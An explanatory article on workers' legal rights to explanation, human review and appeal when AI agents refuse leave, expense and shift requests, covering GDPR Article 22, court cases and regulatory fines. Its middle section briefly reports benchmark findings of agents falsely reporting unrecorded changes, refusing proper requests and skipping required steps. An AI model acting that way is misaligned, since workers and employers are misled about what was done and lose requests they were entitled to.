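# Contesting decisions that AI agents make on workers' requests: rights to explanation, human review and appeal

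## What happens when an AI agent decides a worker's request?

Employees regularly ask their employers for a day off, a different shift, repayment of a train fare, shorter hours for a while, or a desk they can work at with a bad back. Traditionally, a supervisor or someone in the personnel department answers, usually by applying a written policy. A large employer makes many of these small, routine decisions every day.

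Software has done part of this work for years. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software does all or part of a manager's job, such as drawing up rosters or evaluating or disciplining staff. An AI agent is a newer kind of program, built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT). It reads a request in ordinary language, looks up records and rules, and acts on the result, for example by refusing leave in the personnel system.

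A worker who wants to contest an AI agent's refusal may have rights under data protection law, employment law or one of the new AI laws. Which of these rights apply depends largely on whether a person had any say in the refusal, what information the software used, and who can still change the outcome.

### How common algorithmic management is

The OECD produced the first representative figures on algorithmic management across several countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers, held between June and August 2024, at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to an OECD brief on the same survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or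 evaluating workers, compared with 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

Those numbers are high partly because a firm counted if it had any one of 15 kinds of tool, such as a rostering program or a performance leaderboard, with or without AI. Surveys with different questions get different results. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites one in which algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers and another in which only 14.5% of firms use it. It adds that most current tools assist managers and do not replace them.

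None of the 15 tools decides workers' requests. The nearest is software that allocates work schedules. The survey therefore shows how many managers already use software for part of their job, but very little about how often software turns down a worker's request. Its most relevant finding may be that, among managers who use the tools, 28% saw unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% saw the software's logic as hard to follow. Those managers may struggle to explain a decision to a worker who asks about it.

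### Four requests

Suppose four employees of one company each send a request, and the company's agent refuses all four.

- **A shift swap.** A warehouse worker wants to trade her Saturday shift for a colleague's Sunday. The agent refuses because the colleague has no valid forklift certificate.
- **An expense claim.** A salesman claims 60 euros for dinner with a client. The agent refuses because the amount is over the meal limit.
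- **Changed hours.** A clerk asks to start and finish two hours earlier for three months, to care for a parent. The agent refuses because the afternoons are short of staff.
- **Medical leave with an accommodation.** A technician needs six weeks off for back surgery, then work he can do sitting down. The agent refuses because his medical form came in late.

Someone loses a weekend over the swap, while the technician could lose his job. Many laws give rights only against decisions with a significant enough effect, so the technician may have extensive rights and the warehouse worker none, even if the same agent handles both requests in the same way.

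### From request to refusal

The worker first types a request into a chat window or a phone app. In a leave scenario that Microsoft publishes for its agent-building software, the agent accepts the request in natural language and asks for any missing details. Errors can enter at this stage. Workday's *Self-Service Agent Tools*, a list of the actions open to that company's personnel agent, updated on 4 December 2026, includes a leave tool that can propose eight hours when the worker names no amount and the employer has set no default. A part-time worker on four-hour shifts who accepts that proposal without noticing requests the wrong amount. The time-off agent from Harmony, another vendor, shows a summary and waits for explicit confirmation before filing the request, which gives the worker one chance to catch the mistake.

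An agent can prevent a request without refusing it. Workday's agent shows workers only the leave types the system lists them as eligible for, and it limits swaps to colleagues with a matching schedule tag. If the tag is out of date, the worker cannot make the request, so there is no recorded refusal to challenge.

Next the agent fetches records such as leave balances, rosters, certificates and receipts. Wrong data enters mainly at this step. In the swap, for example, the colleague may have renewed his certificate in May without anyone updating the file. The agent would then have reasoned correctly from a false record, and a more capable model would have made the same mistake.

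The agent may also lack context at this step, which is harder to spot because every record it reads may be accurate. For example, the clerk's supervisor has already found someone to cover the afternoons, but they agreed it in the corridor, so no record shows it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks where they could not see the decisive fact about company policy. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases and got 2 to 8 of 60 harmless control cases wrong. The study shows that agents judge poorly when they cannot see the fact that matters. It is not evidence that they refuse too much, because they mostly erred by going ahead when they should have stopped.

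The agent then reads the policy, and may misread it. Workday's policy search reads only the body of a help article, not its title, attachments or linked documents. Ramp, which sells expense software, warns in its *Policy Agent Overview* that its agent cannot interpret images or hyperlinks. If the ordinary meal limit is in the text but the higher limit for client dinners is in a linked file, the salesman's 60-euro dinner will look like a violation.

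Ramp's agent applies its own structured version of the expense policy, with hidden notes, while employees see a separate handbook. Employees get no notice when the agent's version changes. An employee could follow the handbook exactly and still break the rule that the agent applies.

Once the agent has the records and the policy, it decides the request, and at this stage it can fail to apply an exception. For example, it might refuse the technician's request because his form was late, even though it has the record of his hospital stay and the policy allows late forms for good reason. Lori Welty of the leave-software company FINEOS describes this kind of case in a July 2026 episode of the law firm Seyfarth's podcast, *Take It or Leave It*. She points out that many leave laws let an employer waive a notice period or a paperwork deadline, and that someone has to ask why the worker missed it.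 Her colleague Patricia Zuniga adds that AI tends to follow the general pattern, whereas leave and accommodation consist largely of unusual cases.

Agents do not follow policies reliably even when no exception is involved. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested agents on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. They wanted to prevent agents from taking forbidden actions or skipping steps such as an identity check. An agent running on GPT 5.4, now an older model, succeeded in all four attempts on 42% of tasks on average, and on 62% when a second program checked its progress through the procedure. Customer service isn't personnel work, and newer models probably do better, but a worker might still reasonably wonder whether sending the same request again would get a different answer.

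The agent now records the result in the personnel system, and this step can fail. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a test in which a user asks the agent to record an authorisation for an employee and the system rejects the entry. The agent passes if it reports that it recorded nothing. The benchmark includes among its violations both telling someone that a record has changed when it hasn't and declining a proper request. A false report could be worse for a worker than an honest refusal, because she might stay home on a day when she is still scheduled to work.

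Finally the worker receives the result, often in a line or two. "Not approved: does not meet policy" would fit all four refusals, though one came from a stale record, one from a misread rule, one from a conversation the agent had no record of and one from an exception it did not apply. These errors need different remedies. The warehouse worker needs someone to correct a file, and the technician needs someone to use judgment. The errors also differ in how many people they harm. A stale certificate affects a few people, while a misread meal limit affects everyone who takes a client to dinner. Zuniga warns of this wider harm when she says that AI repeats an error across a whole population.

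### Human involvement, human review, and getting an answer

Human involvement means that a manager reads the agent's recommendation and decides before any refusal takes effect. Human review means that someone re-examines a refusal already made and has the power to change it. People in the industry also talk about a "human in the loop", who checks each output before it becomes final, and a "human on the loop", who watches the system as a whole and steps in when something seems wrong. A human on the loop may never see the technician's case.

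The main rule on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers solely automated decisions, those in which no person had real influence on the outcome before it took effect. Human involvement before that point can therefore remove the worker's rights under the rule, including the right to have a person review the decision afterwards. This distinction is hard to apply when a manager approves whatever the agent recommends, and people do tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias.

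An explanation is the reasons for a particular decision, given to the worker it affects. Welty's standard for a leave decision is a good one. The employer should be able to state the days worked, the law that applies and the result of the calculation, without mentioning the machine. For the technician, the explanation would be "your form was due on the 3rd and arrived on the 10th".

Contesting the decision means challenging it with one's own facts or arguments and receiving an answer. The technician sends his hospital discharge letter, and somebody has to respond to it. An appeal is a formal contest decided by someone other than the first decision-maker. An explanation does not change the decision, but without one the technician would not know to send the letter. DMEC, an American association of leave professionals, writes in its November 2025 brief *Artificial Intelligence in Workplace Leave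 and Accommodation Management* that automated denials without explanation can end in legal disputes. It suggests that lawmakers encourage employers to review contested leave decisions and set up clear ways to challenge them. The suggestion is notable because it comes from the people who administer leave rather than from a union.

### What deployed agents may refuse on their own

Ramp's expense agent can approve a request alone but cannot reject one, according to the company's documentation, which is a more reliable guide to what the product can do than to how well it works. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains that the agent can approve an expense that clearly fits the policy if the employer has switched that on. It sends unclear cases to a person, and for clear violations it recommends rejection to a reviewer, who makes the final decision. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense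 policy for AI* reports that the agent handles over a million expenses a month and that three of every four in-policy expenses are approved without a human seeing them.

So a person would probably have refused the salesman's 60 euros on the agent's advice, which the salesman could not read. The software has the material for a decent explanation, since it logs the agent's reasoning, the policy text it cited and the version of the policy it used, but employees cannot see the agent's assessments.

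Workday's agent also leaves refusals of time off to people. Managers can use it to approve requests, deny them or send them back for changes, one at a time, and they must add a comment when they deny one. These tools don't cover longer leaves of absence, such as the technician's six weeks. When a worker asks the agent for her past requests, the denied ones don't appear. Workday's *Set Up Self-Service Agent* explains that employers choose which skills to switch on and for whom, so the agent may have quite different powers at different companies. Workday's *Workforce Management Agent* advertises more independence for shift swaps, which the agent handles, alerting managers for final approval "only when needed". A one-page description from Workday (2026) shows an agent offering to help a worker with an injured foot request temporary remote work as an accommodation, with complex cases going to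 a human.

The software that openly refuses people on its own is often simpler. NICE's *Approval Rules* for staff scheduling contain no language model. An employer sets staffing levels, and the program uses them to approve time off, decline it or send the request to a manager. The employer can also have it decline every request whenever the team is short. For "self-swap" requests, the staffing chart offers only approve or decline, not referral to a manager. In Oracle's *Approval Enhancements for Cover and Swap Shift Requests*, the system also declines pending swaps that conflict with accepted ones or fail a validation check. If an employer puts a chat agent in front of rules like these, the warehouse worker gets an instant no and can't tell whether the agent or the rules produced it. The difference can still matter in law because, as the OECD brief notes, the EU's AI Act covers only some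 algorithmic management tools.

Many employers automate less than the products allow. The University of Rochester's *Shift Swaps*, a staff guide updated in April 2026, still requires a manager to approve a trade after two employees have agreed to it. Others are automating more. FedScoop (2026) reports that Workday's public-sector arm plans to launch an agent for US federal personnel actions in March 2027.

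The best-known complaint about automated refusals comes from Amazon, where more than 200 disabled corporate employees wrote to executives alleging that "automated" or "semi-automated" systems deny accommodation requests in breach of US disability law, according to HR Grapevine's *'Systemic discrimination'* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that in a survey circulated by one employee, over 71% of disabled respondents said Amazon had denied or failed to meet most of their requests. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the figure is a poor guide to Amazon's overall refusal rate. Amazon denied an earlier accusation that it had designed the system to push people into resigning. The difference between "automated" and "semi-automated" matters because it affects what the employees can complain about. If a person weighed each request before refusing it, the employees have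 a complaint about that person's judgment. If the person only passed on the software's answer, they may also have a complaint about automated decision-making.

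## When does European data protection law treat a refusal as an automated decision?

The GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs what organisations do with information about people. It holds one organisation, called the controller, answerable for each use. When a worker asks for leave or a shift swap, the controller is normally the employer, even if another company built the agent.

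Article 22 of the GDPR, the regulation's main rule on automated decisions, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a refusal falls under the article, the employer needs one of three justifications for leaving the decision to software, and usually has to let the worker put her case to a person. Otherwise, she still has other rights over her data, such as seeing her file, but the GDPR doesn't entitle her to a human reviewer.

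### Decision, solely automated, significant effect

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that three conditions must all be met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Lawyers call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores it concerned.

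The court read "decision" broadly. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so refusing a request counts as a decision just as imposing a penalty does. The word may even cover the agent described earlier, which never refuses anything but shows workers only the leave types they are eligible for. A worker who can't select carer's leave has in effect been refused it, though she would have trouble proving when.

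Whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing is harder to determine. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that a person's part in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the result and should look at all the relevant data. The software doesn't have to be intelligent, so a staffing program that declines every request that would take staffing below a fixed headcount is as automated as an agent built on the newest language model.

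An employer could still argue that some refusals are too mechanical to fall under Article 22. The preamble refers to decisions that evaluate "personal aspects", and comparing a 60-euro dinner with a meal limit hardly evaluates the salesman. But Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that profiling (using data to assess or predict things about a person) is an example rather than a requirement. The CJEU did not need to settle this in SCHUFA, because a credit score is plainly profiling.

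For most workers' requests, whether a refusal counts will depend on whether its effect is legal or "similarly significant". A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for instance by ending a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. "Similarly significant" is much vaguer. Under the regulators' guidelines, it depends on how seriously the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against anyone. The guidelines' examples include losing a job opportunity, but not being refused a Saturday off.

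### When an employer may automate anyway

An employer may leave a significant decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the worker, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the worker has explicitly consented.

The contract exception applies only if automating the decision is "necessary", so it is narrower than it seems for employment. Managers have long answered leave requests themselves, so an employer would struggle to show that only software can do it. Regulators accept in their guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of job applications might need software to draw up a shortlist, and a very large employer could try the same argument for its staff's requests. But the requests that arrive in such numbers, like shift swaps and expense claims, mostly have effects too minor to fall under Article 22, while requests for medical leave are rare enough for people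 to read.

A law that authorises automated decisions must itself protect the people affected. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that such a law can't relax the GDPR's general principles, including the rule that data must be accurate and up to date. A government therefore could not pass a law that lets employers' agents refuse leave based on any records they hold, regardless of whether those records are accurate and up to date.

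For employers, consent is the weakest of the three exceptions. It must be freely given, and European regulators have long doubted that employees can freely refuse their employer. The doubt is stronger if the agent is the only way to send a request, because a worker who withholds consent then can't ask for leave at all. An employer that wanted to rely on consent would at least need to let workers send requests to a human manager instead, with no added delay or penalty.

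If the employer relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the worker get a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The technician, for example, would be able to send in his hospital discharge letter, and someone with the power to approve his leave would have to read it. Where a law authorises the automation, SCHUFA requires that law to provide at least the same safeguards.

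These safeguards apply to lawful automated decisions. If no exception covers the decision, the employer has broken the law by letting the agent make it. The worker can then complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and may claim compensation for harm.

Health data have extra protection. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may not be based on them, even where one of the exceptions applies, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Employers usually handle medical certificates under a different GDPR permission, the one for carrying out duties under employment law, which doesn't satisfy Article 22(4). A company can therefore be entitled to hold the technician's medical form but not to let an agent make a decision based on it without human involvement.

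### A prohibition, or a right that the worker must invoke?

Regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Some lawyers read it as a right that each worker must invoke, because it is worded as a right "not to be subject to" a decision and appears in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. On their reading, an employer could let its agent refuse a worker's requests until that worker protested.

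The regulators had the stronger argument even before the courts considered the question. If automated decisions were lawful until someone objected, it would be odd to list explicit consent as an exception, since a person who was content could simply not object. Reading Article 22(1) as a veto also gives the least protection to people who don't know that software refused them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU agreed with the regulators, calling Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" that can be infringed even if nobody invokes it individually.

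This helps workers because the clerk doesn't need to have demanded that a human decide before the refusal, and a regulator can act against an employer's whole system based on a few complaints.

### SCHUFA and the manager who always agrees

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

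The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's defence, which is close to what an employer would say about an agent that "only recommends". According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, and the CJEU held that producing it was already an automated decision under Article 22, even though the bank acted on it later.

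The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank would have to explain that logic but generally wouldn't know it.

Suppose an agent recommends refusing the clerk's new hours and her manager clicks "confirm", as he does with nearly every recommendation. Under SCHUFA, she has a good argument that the recommendation was the decision. The argument might fail, because the CJEU tied its reasoning to a situation with three parties. Here one employer runs the agent, employs the manager and is responsible for both, so the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller. A court could reach the same result more directly by finding that the manager's click was not real human involvement.

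Whether a refusal counts as an automated decision will depend on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved. An acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence. If an agent is right 98 times in 100, a careful manager will accept about 98 of its decisions, and a manager who never reads anything will accept those too. The other two cases would be more telling. Relevant facts include whether the manager had the records open, whether he could have found out that someone had already agreed to cover the clerk's afternoons, how long he took, and whether he has ever overruled the agent.

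The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This would be difficult for a manager who sees only the agent's summary, because the summary would leave out anything the agent had no record of, such as a conversation in the corridor.

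### The Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam

The most detailed court rulings on Article 22 at work come from cases brought by ride-hailing drivers. A group of British drivers and one from Portugal, supported by the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), sued Uber and its competitor Ola in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. Much of what the drivers wanted was information, since under the GDPR people are entitled to an account of the logic behind automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) notes that there was disagreement about how closely this right is tied to Article 22.

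The drivers won little under Article 22 when the Amsterdam District Court ruled in March 2021. Uber's system for matching drivers to passengers was automated, but the court found that it did not affect drivers significantly, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* recounts. The drivers also lost over deactivation, where Uber closes a driver's account so that he can no longer get work through the app. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

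The drivers did better against Ola, which deducted money from drivers' earnings. Their union, ADCU, reports in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber* that the court classed the deductions as automated decisions, which gave drivers additional rights to challenge them.

Another Amsterdam ruling from that spring ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed, as described in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling is a weak guide to what Article 22 requires, because Uber did not appear to defend itself and the court therefore never tested the company's account of its human checks.

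The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023 and reversed much of this. In the deactivation case, Uber again relied on its investigators, a risk team in Kraków, but the court found that Uber had not shown their work to be much more than a purely symbolic act. The court's reasons, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, were that nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases of the team contacting a driver after the first warning and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, as Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, explains. The ruling covered three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

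Uber's procedure looked respectable on paper in both courts. It required two people to agree, which is more scrutiny than most refused expense claims will get. Uber lost on appeal because it couldn't show that those people did anything that might have changed the outcome. An employer that wants to rely on its managers' judgment would need records of that judgment, including some cases in which the managers overruled the system.

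The appeal court also took a broader view of what affects a driver significantly. The second Uber case concerned the matching system, the setting of fares in advance, and drivers' average ratings. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* page on the case, the court ordered Uber to grant the drivers' requests for information. It treated both matching and pricing as automated decisions with a significant effect. The system that allocates all of a driver's trips largely determines his income, even though no single trip makes much difference. Ola had to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in allocating work and fares, according to TaxiPoint, a trade publication. The court rejected the companies' trade secrecy arguments as disproportionate.

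The drivers won their case but still did not get their information. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It set the penalties at 584,000 euros, plus 4,000 for each further day, as WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports. The penalties were for withholding the explanation, not for the dismissals. The drivers had first gone to court three years earlier, which is a long wait for the reasons behind a dismissal and far too long for the reasons behind a refused day off.

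A foundation called WIE International has brought a collective action on behalf of everyone who has driven for Uber in any of seven countries since December 2020. It argues that Uber's automated pay and trip allocation break the prohibition in Article 22. The published extract of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. No court has tested this estimate.

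### What regulators have punished

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reached similar conclusions in a food delivery case that involved no dispute over token reviewers. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, 2.6 million euros. Foodinho's software gave each rider an "excellence score", and riders with higher scores could book working hours first. The Garante held that the scoring significantly affected riders, because it could give or deny them work at particular times, and that Foodinho gave them no proper way to reach a person or contest the result.

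The Garante fined Foodinho again in 2024, this time 5 million euros, in a case involving more than 35,000 riders. The investigation began after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery and the rider's account was then deactivated. Among other breaches, the company still did not give riders adequate means to contest automated decisions, including account blocks.

The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about them. The case started with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*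 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in these decisions, and that even a temporary block was significant because the driver could not earn anything through the app while it lasted.

Uber has appealed the fine. The company says that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Even if the fine survives, it may well be reduced. Close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been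 annulled or is under challenge, by a count cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

All these cases are about platform workers, who are paid by the job and can lose their whole income because of an automated decision. An employee on a monthly salary who is refused a shift swap still gets paid. The courts' reasoning about token human checks therefore applies to employees almost unchanged, but their findings about significant effect apply less easily.

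### The four requests under Article 22

In the first case, the agent refuses all four requests with no person involved. Each refusal is therefore a solely automated decision, so whether the law's rules on such decisions apply depends on the refusal's effect on the worker.

The warehouse worker probably has no claim, because she loses one free Saturday and can ask again next week. Her case would be stronger if the agent kept refusing her swaps for months because of the same outdated certificate. Foodinho's riders and Uber's drivers both won on systems that made many small decisions about when people worked or which jobs they got, and she could argue that the effects of her refusals should be added up too. None of these rulings does that for an employee with fixed pay, and a court might well say that repeated inconvenience isn't comparable to a legal effect.

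Losing 60 euros won't change the salesman's life, but if he has a legal right to the money, under his contract or national law, the refusal arguably has a legal effect, whatever the sum. Ola's deductions support this argument, since they also took away money that drivers would otherwise have received. The counterargument is that if the company owes him the 60 euros, it still owes them after the agent refuses, and he can sue. On that view very few refusals at work would have legal effects, which seems too narrow for a rule meant to protect people who are unlikely to sue.

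The clerk's request is the most uncertain of the four. Three months of different hours might decide whether she can look after her parent and keep her job, which would surely be significant, or might only save her the cost of a carer for two hours a day. Under the regulators' guidelines, a person's circumstances and choices matter, so the answer may depend on facts about her family that the agent never asked for. The employer has to know whether Article 22 applies before it switches the agent on, so the cautious course is to treat every request of this kind as significant.

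The technician almost certainly meets the test, because he may have a statutory right to the leave and could lose either his operation or his job without it. The employer would then need one of the three exceptions to automate the decision, and even with one, Article 22(4)'s limit on using sensitive data would be an obstacle. A request for six weeks off for surgery is itself health information, and the CJEU has interpreted the category of sensitive data broadly in other cases. The employer might reply that the agent considered only the date on the form, not his back problem, but that would be a weak defence.

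If a person confirms the refusals, however, as Ramp's and Workday's designs provide, the technician and the clerk would have to show that this person had no real part in the decision, and to do so without access to the company's systems. Uber lost the deactivation appeal because it could not substantiate its own account, so a worker may not need to prove much. But she needs enough evidence to bring the question before a regulator or a court, and a refusal that reads "Not approved: does not meet policy" does not show who decided.

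### The UK's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026.

Unlike an employer in the EU, a British employer may now generally let software make significant decisions on its own, without having to justify them by contract, legal authorisation or consent. Article 22C requires the employer to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including health data. Under Article 22B, these can be solely automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law calls for it and there is also a substantial public interest.

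Article 22A puts the test for human involvement into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations under Article 22D that specify what counts as meaningful involvement and which effects are significant enough. Those regulations could therefore settle the clerk's case either way.

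Of the four employees, the clerk is the most affected by the change. In an EU country, her employer probably may not leave a significant refusal to the agent. In Britain it may, as long as it tells her and gives her a way to reach a person who can reverse the decision. She no longer has the protection of a human deciding first, but she has a clearer route to human review afterwards, which may help her more in practice if her employer's managers were only clicking "confirm". The technician's position hardly changes, because of his health data. The warehouse worker and the salesman must still meet the significant-effect threshold, which the UK has kept.

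### The EU's own proposal, and the 2027 inspections

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision, as PPC Land explains. This last change would be the most valuable to employers, because it would remove the best objection to using the contract exception at work, which is that a manager could have handled the request.

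EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had doubts too. The Council of the EU, where they negotiate, circulated a compromise text in February 2026. A draft from these talks appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The change could return, since one institution's draft is only a negotiating position.

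The package has since split. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI rules on 7 May 2026, but the part that amends the GDPR fell behind, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In late August, PPC Land still described the text of Article 22 as unsettled. Nothing published since then points to a final agreement, and in early December 2026 compliance advisers were still telling employers to prepare for checks under the existing article. For a worker refused today, the text that has applied since 2018 is still the one to rely on.

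Each year the national regulators investigate one subject together. In November 2026 the EDPB announced that the subject for 2027 will be automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* and the headline of CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also started with hiring and gathered evidence from 30 employers.

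Neither regulator is examining requests from people who already have a job. The inspections could still help these workers, because a recruiter who rejects candidates with one click raises the same doubt as a manager who confirms refusals with one click, and a finding on how much attention that click requires would apply to both. The inspections are unlikely to clarify when the refusal of a shift, a dinner or three months of earlier starts has a significant effect. Losing the chance of a job easily meets that threshold, so regulators will have little reason to say where it lies for these smaller requests.

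## What explanation is the worker owed, and can an agent give a true one?

In the EU, Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what an employer must tell a worker about an automated decision. The employer must provide this information without being asked, under Article 13 when it collects data from the worker and under Article 14 when it gets data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets her ask for the information later, including after a decision against her, and the employer normally has a month to answer.

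All three articles require, in the same words, that the employer disclose its use of automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the worker. The duty applies "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22, so the technician can probably demand information about the logic behind the refusal of his request, but the warehouse worker probably can't.

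However small the decision, every worker can still ask for a copy of their own data and have mistakes corrected. This is of limited help to the warehouse worker, because the outdated forklift certificate is in her colleague's file, and only he can ask to see it and have it corrected.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether these articles entitle anyone to the reasons for a particular decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2017 that the GDPR creates a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that year that it doesn't. They pointed out that the safeguards listed in Article 22(3) don't include an explanation of the decision. The GDPR mentions one only in its preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights. They also argued that an employer has to give the information in Articles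 13 and 14 before it decides anything, so that information can only describe the system in general. They said Article 15 should mean the same thing because it has the same wording.

On that reading, the clerk would learn that an agent compares requests with staffing levels, but not which afternoons were short-staffed. The main counterargument was that the right to contest a decision is little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

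The CJEU accepted the counterargument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, contrary to its poor rating. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce that decision, and CK went back to court.

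The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the software worked and why it produced their result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the software used. An employer therefore can't meet the duty by giving a plausible reason that didn't affect the outcome. It also can't refuse on the ground that a language model is too complicated to explain, because the court held that complexity doesn't remove the duty.

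The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value she scored on each factor, and a year of other people's scores to check them against. The CJEU held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. An employer that answered the clerk with 40 pages of agent logs would fail for the same reason. The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like CK's, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For the clerk, that could be a single sentence saying how many more people were needed in the afternoons.

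The ruling does little to clarify which decisions are significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The court did not discuss whether losing a 10-euro phone contract meets the threshold, because the questions it received were based on the premise that Article 22 applied. The salesman could cite the case in support of his 60-euro claim, but it wouldn't decide the matter.

### Who weighs trade secrets

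Many employers buy their agents from vendors, which may treat the agent's instructions and settings as trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when doing so would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case.

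The employer therefore doesn't make the final decision about what stays secret, as Uber and Ola had already found in Amsterdam. The worker still has to complain or sue before anyone else looks at the information, and she may then receive only part of it. But for most routine requests, secrecy is a weak reason to withhold an explanation. A rule that three clerks must be at work until five o'clock is very unlikely to be a trade secret, and the employer can say how many people are on the roster without naming them.

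### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to explanation, which can apply even when a person made the final decision. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an employer or other deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the manager seriously considered the agent's recommendation before refusing the clerk's request, the clerk can no longer rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but might be able to rely on Article 86.

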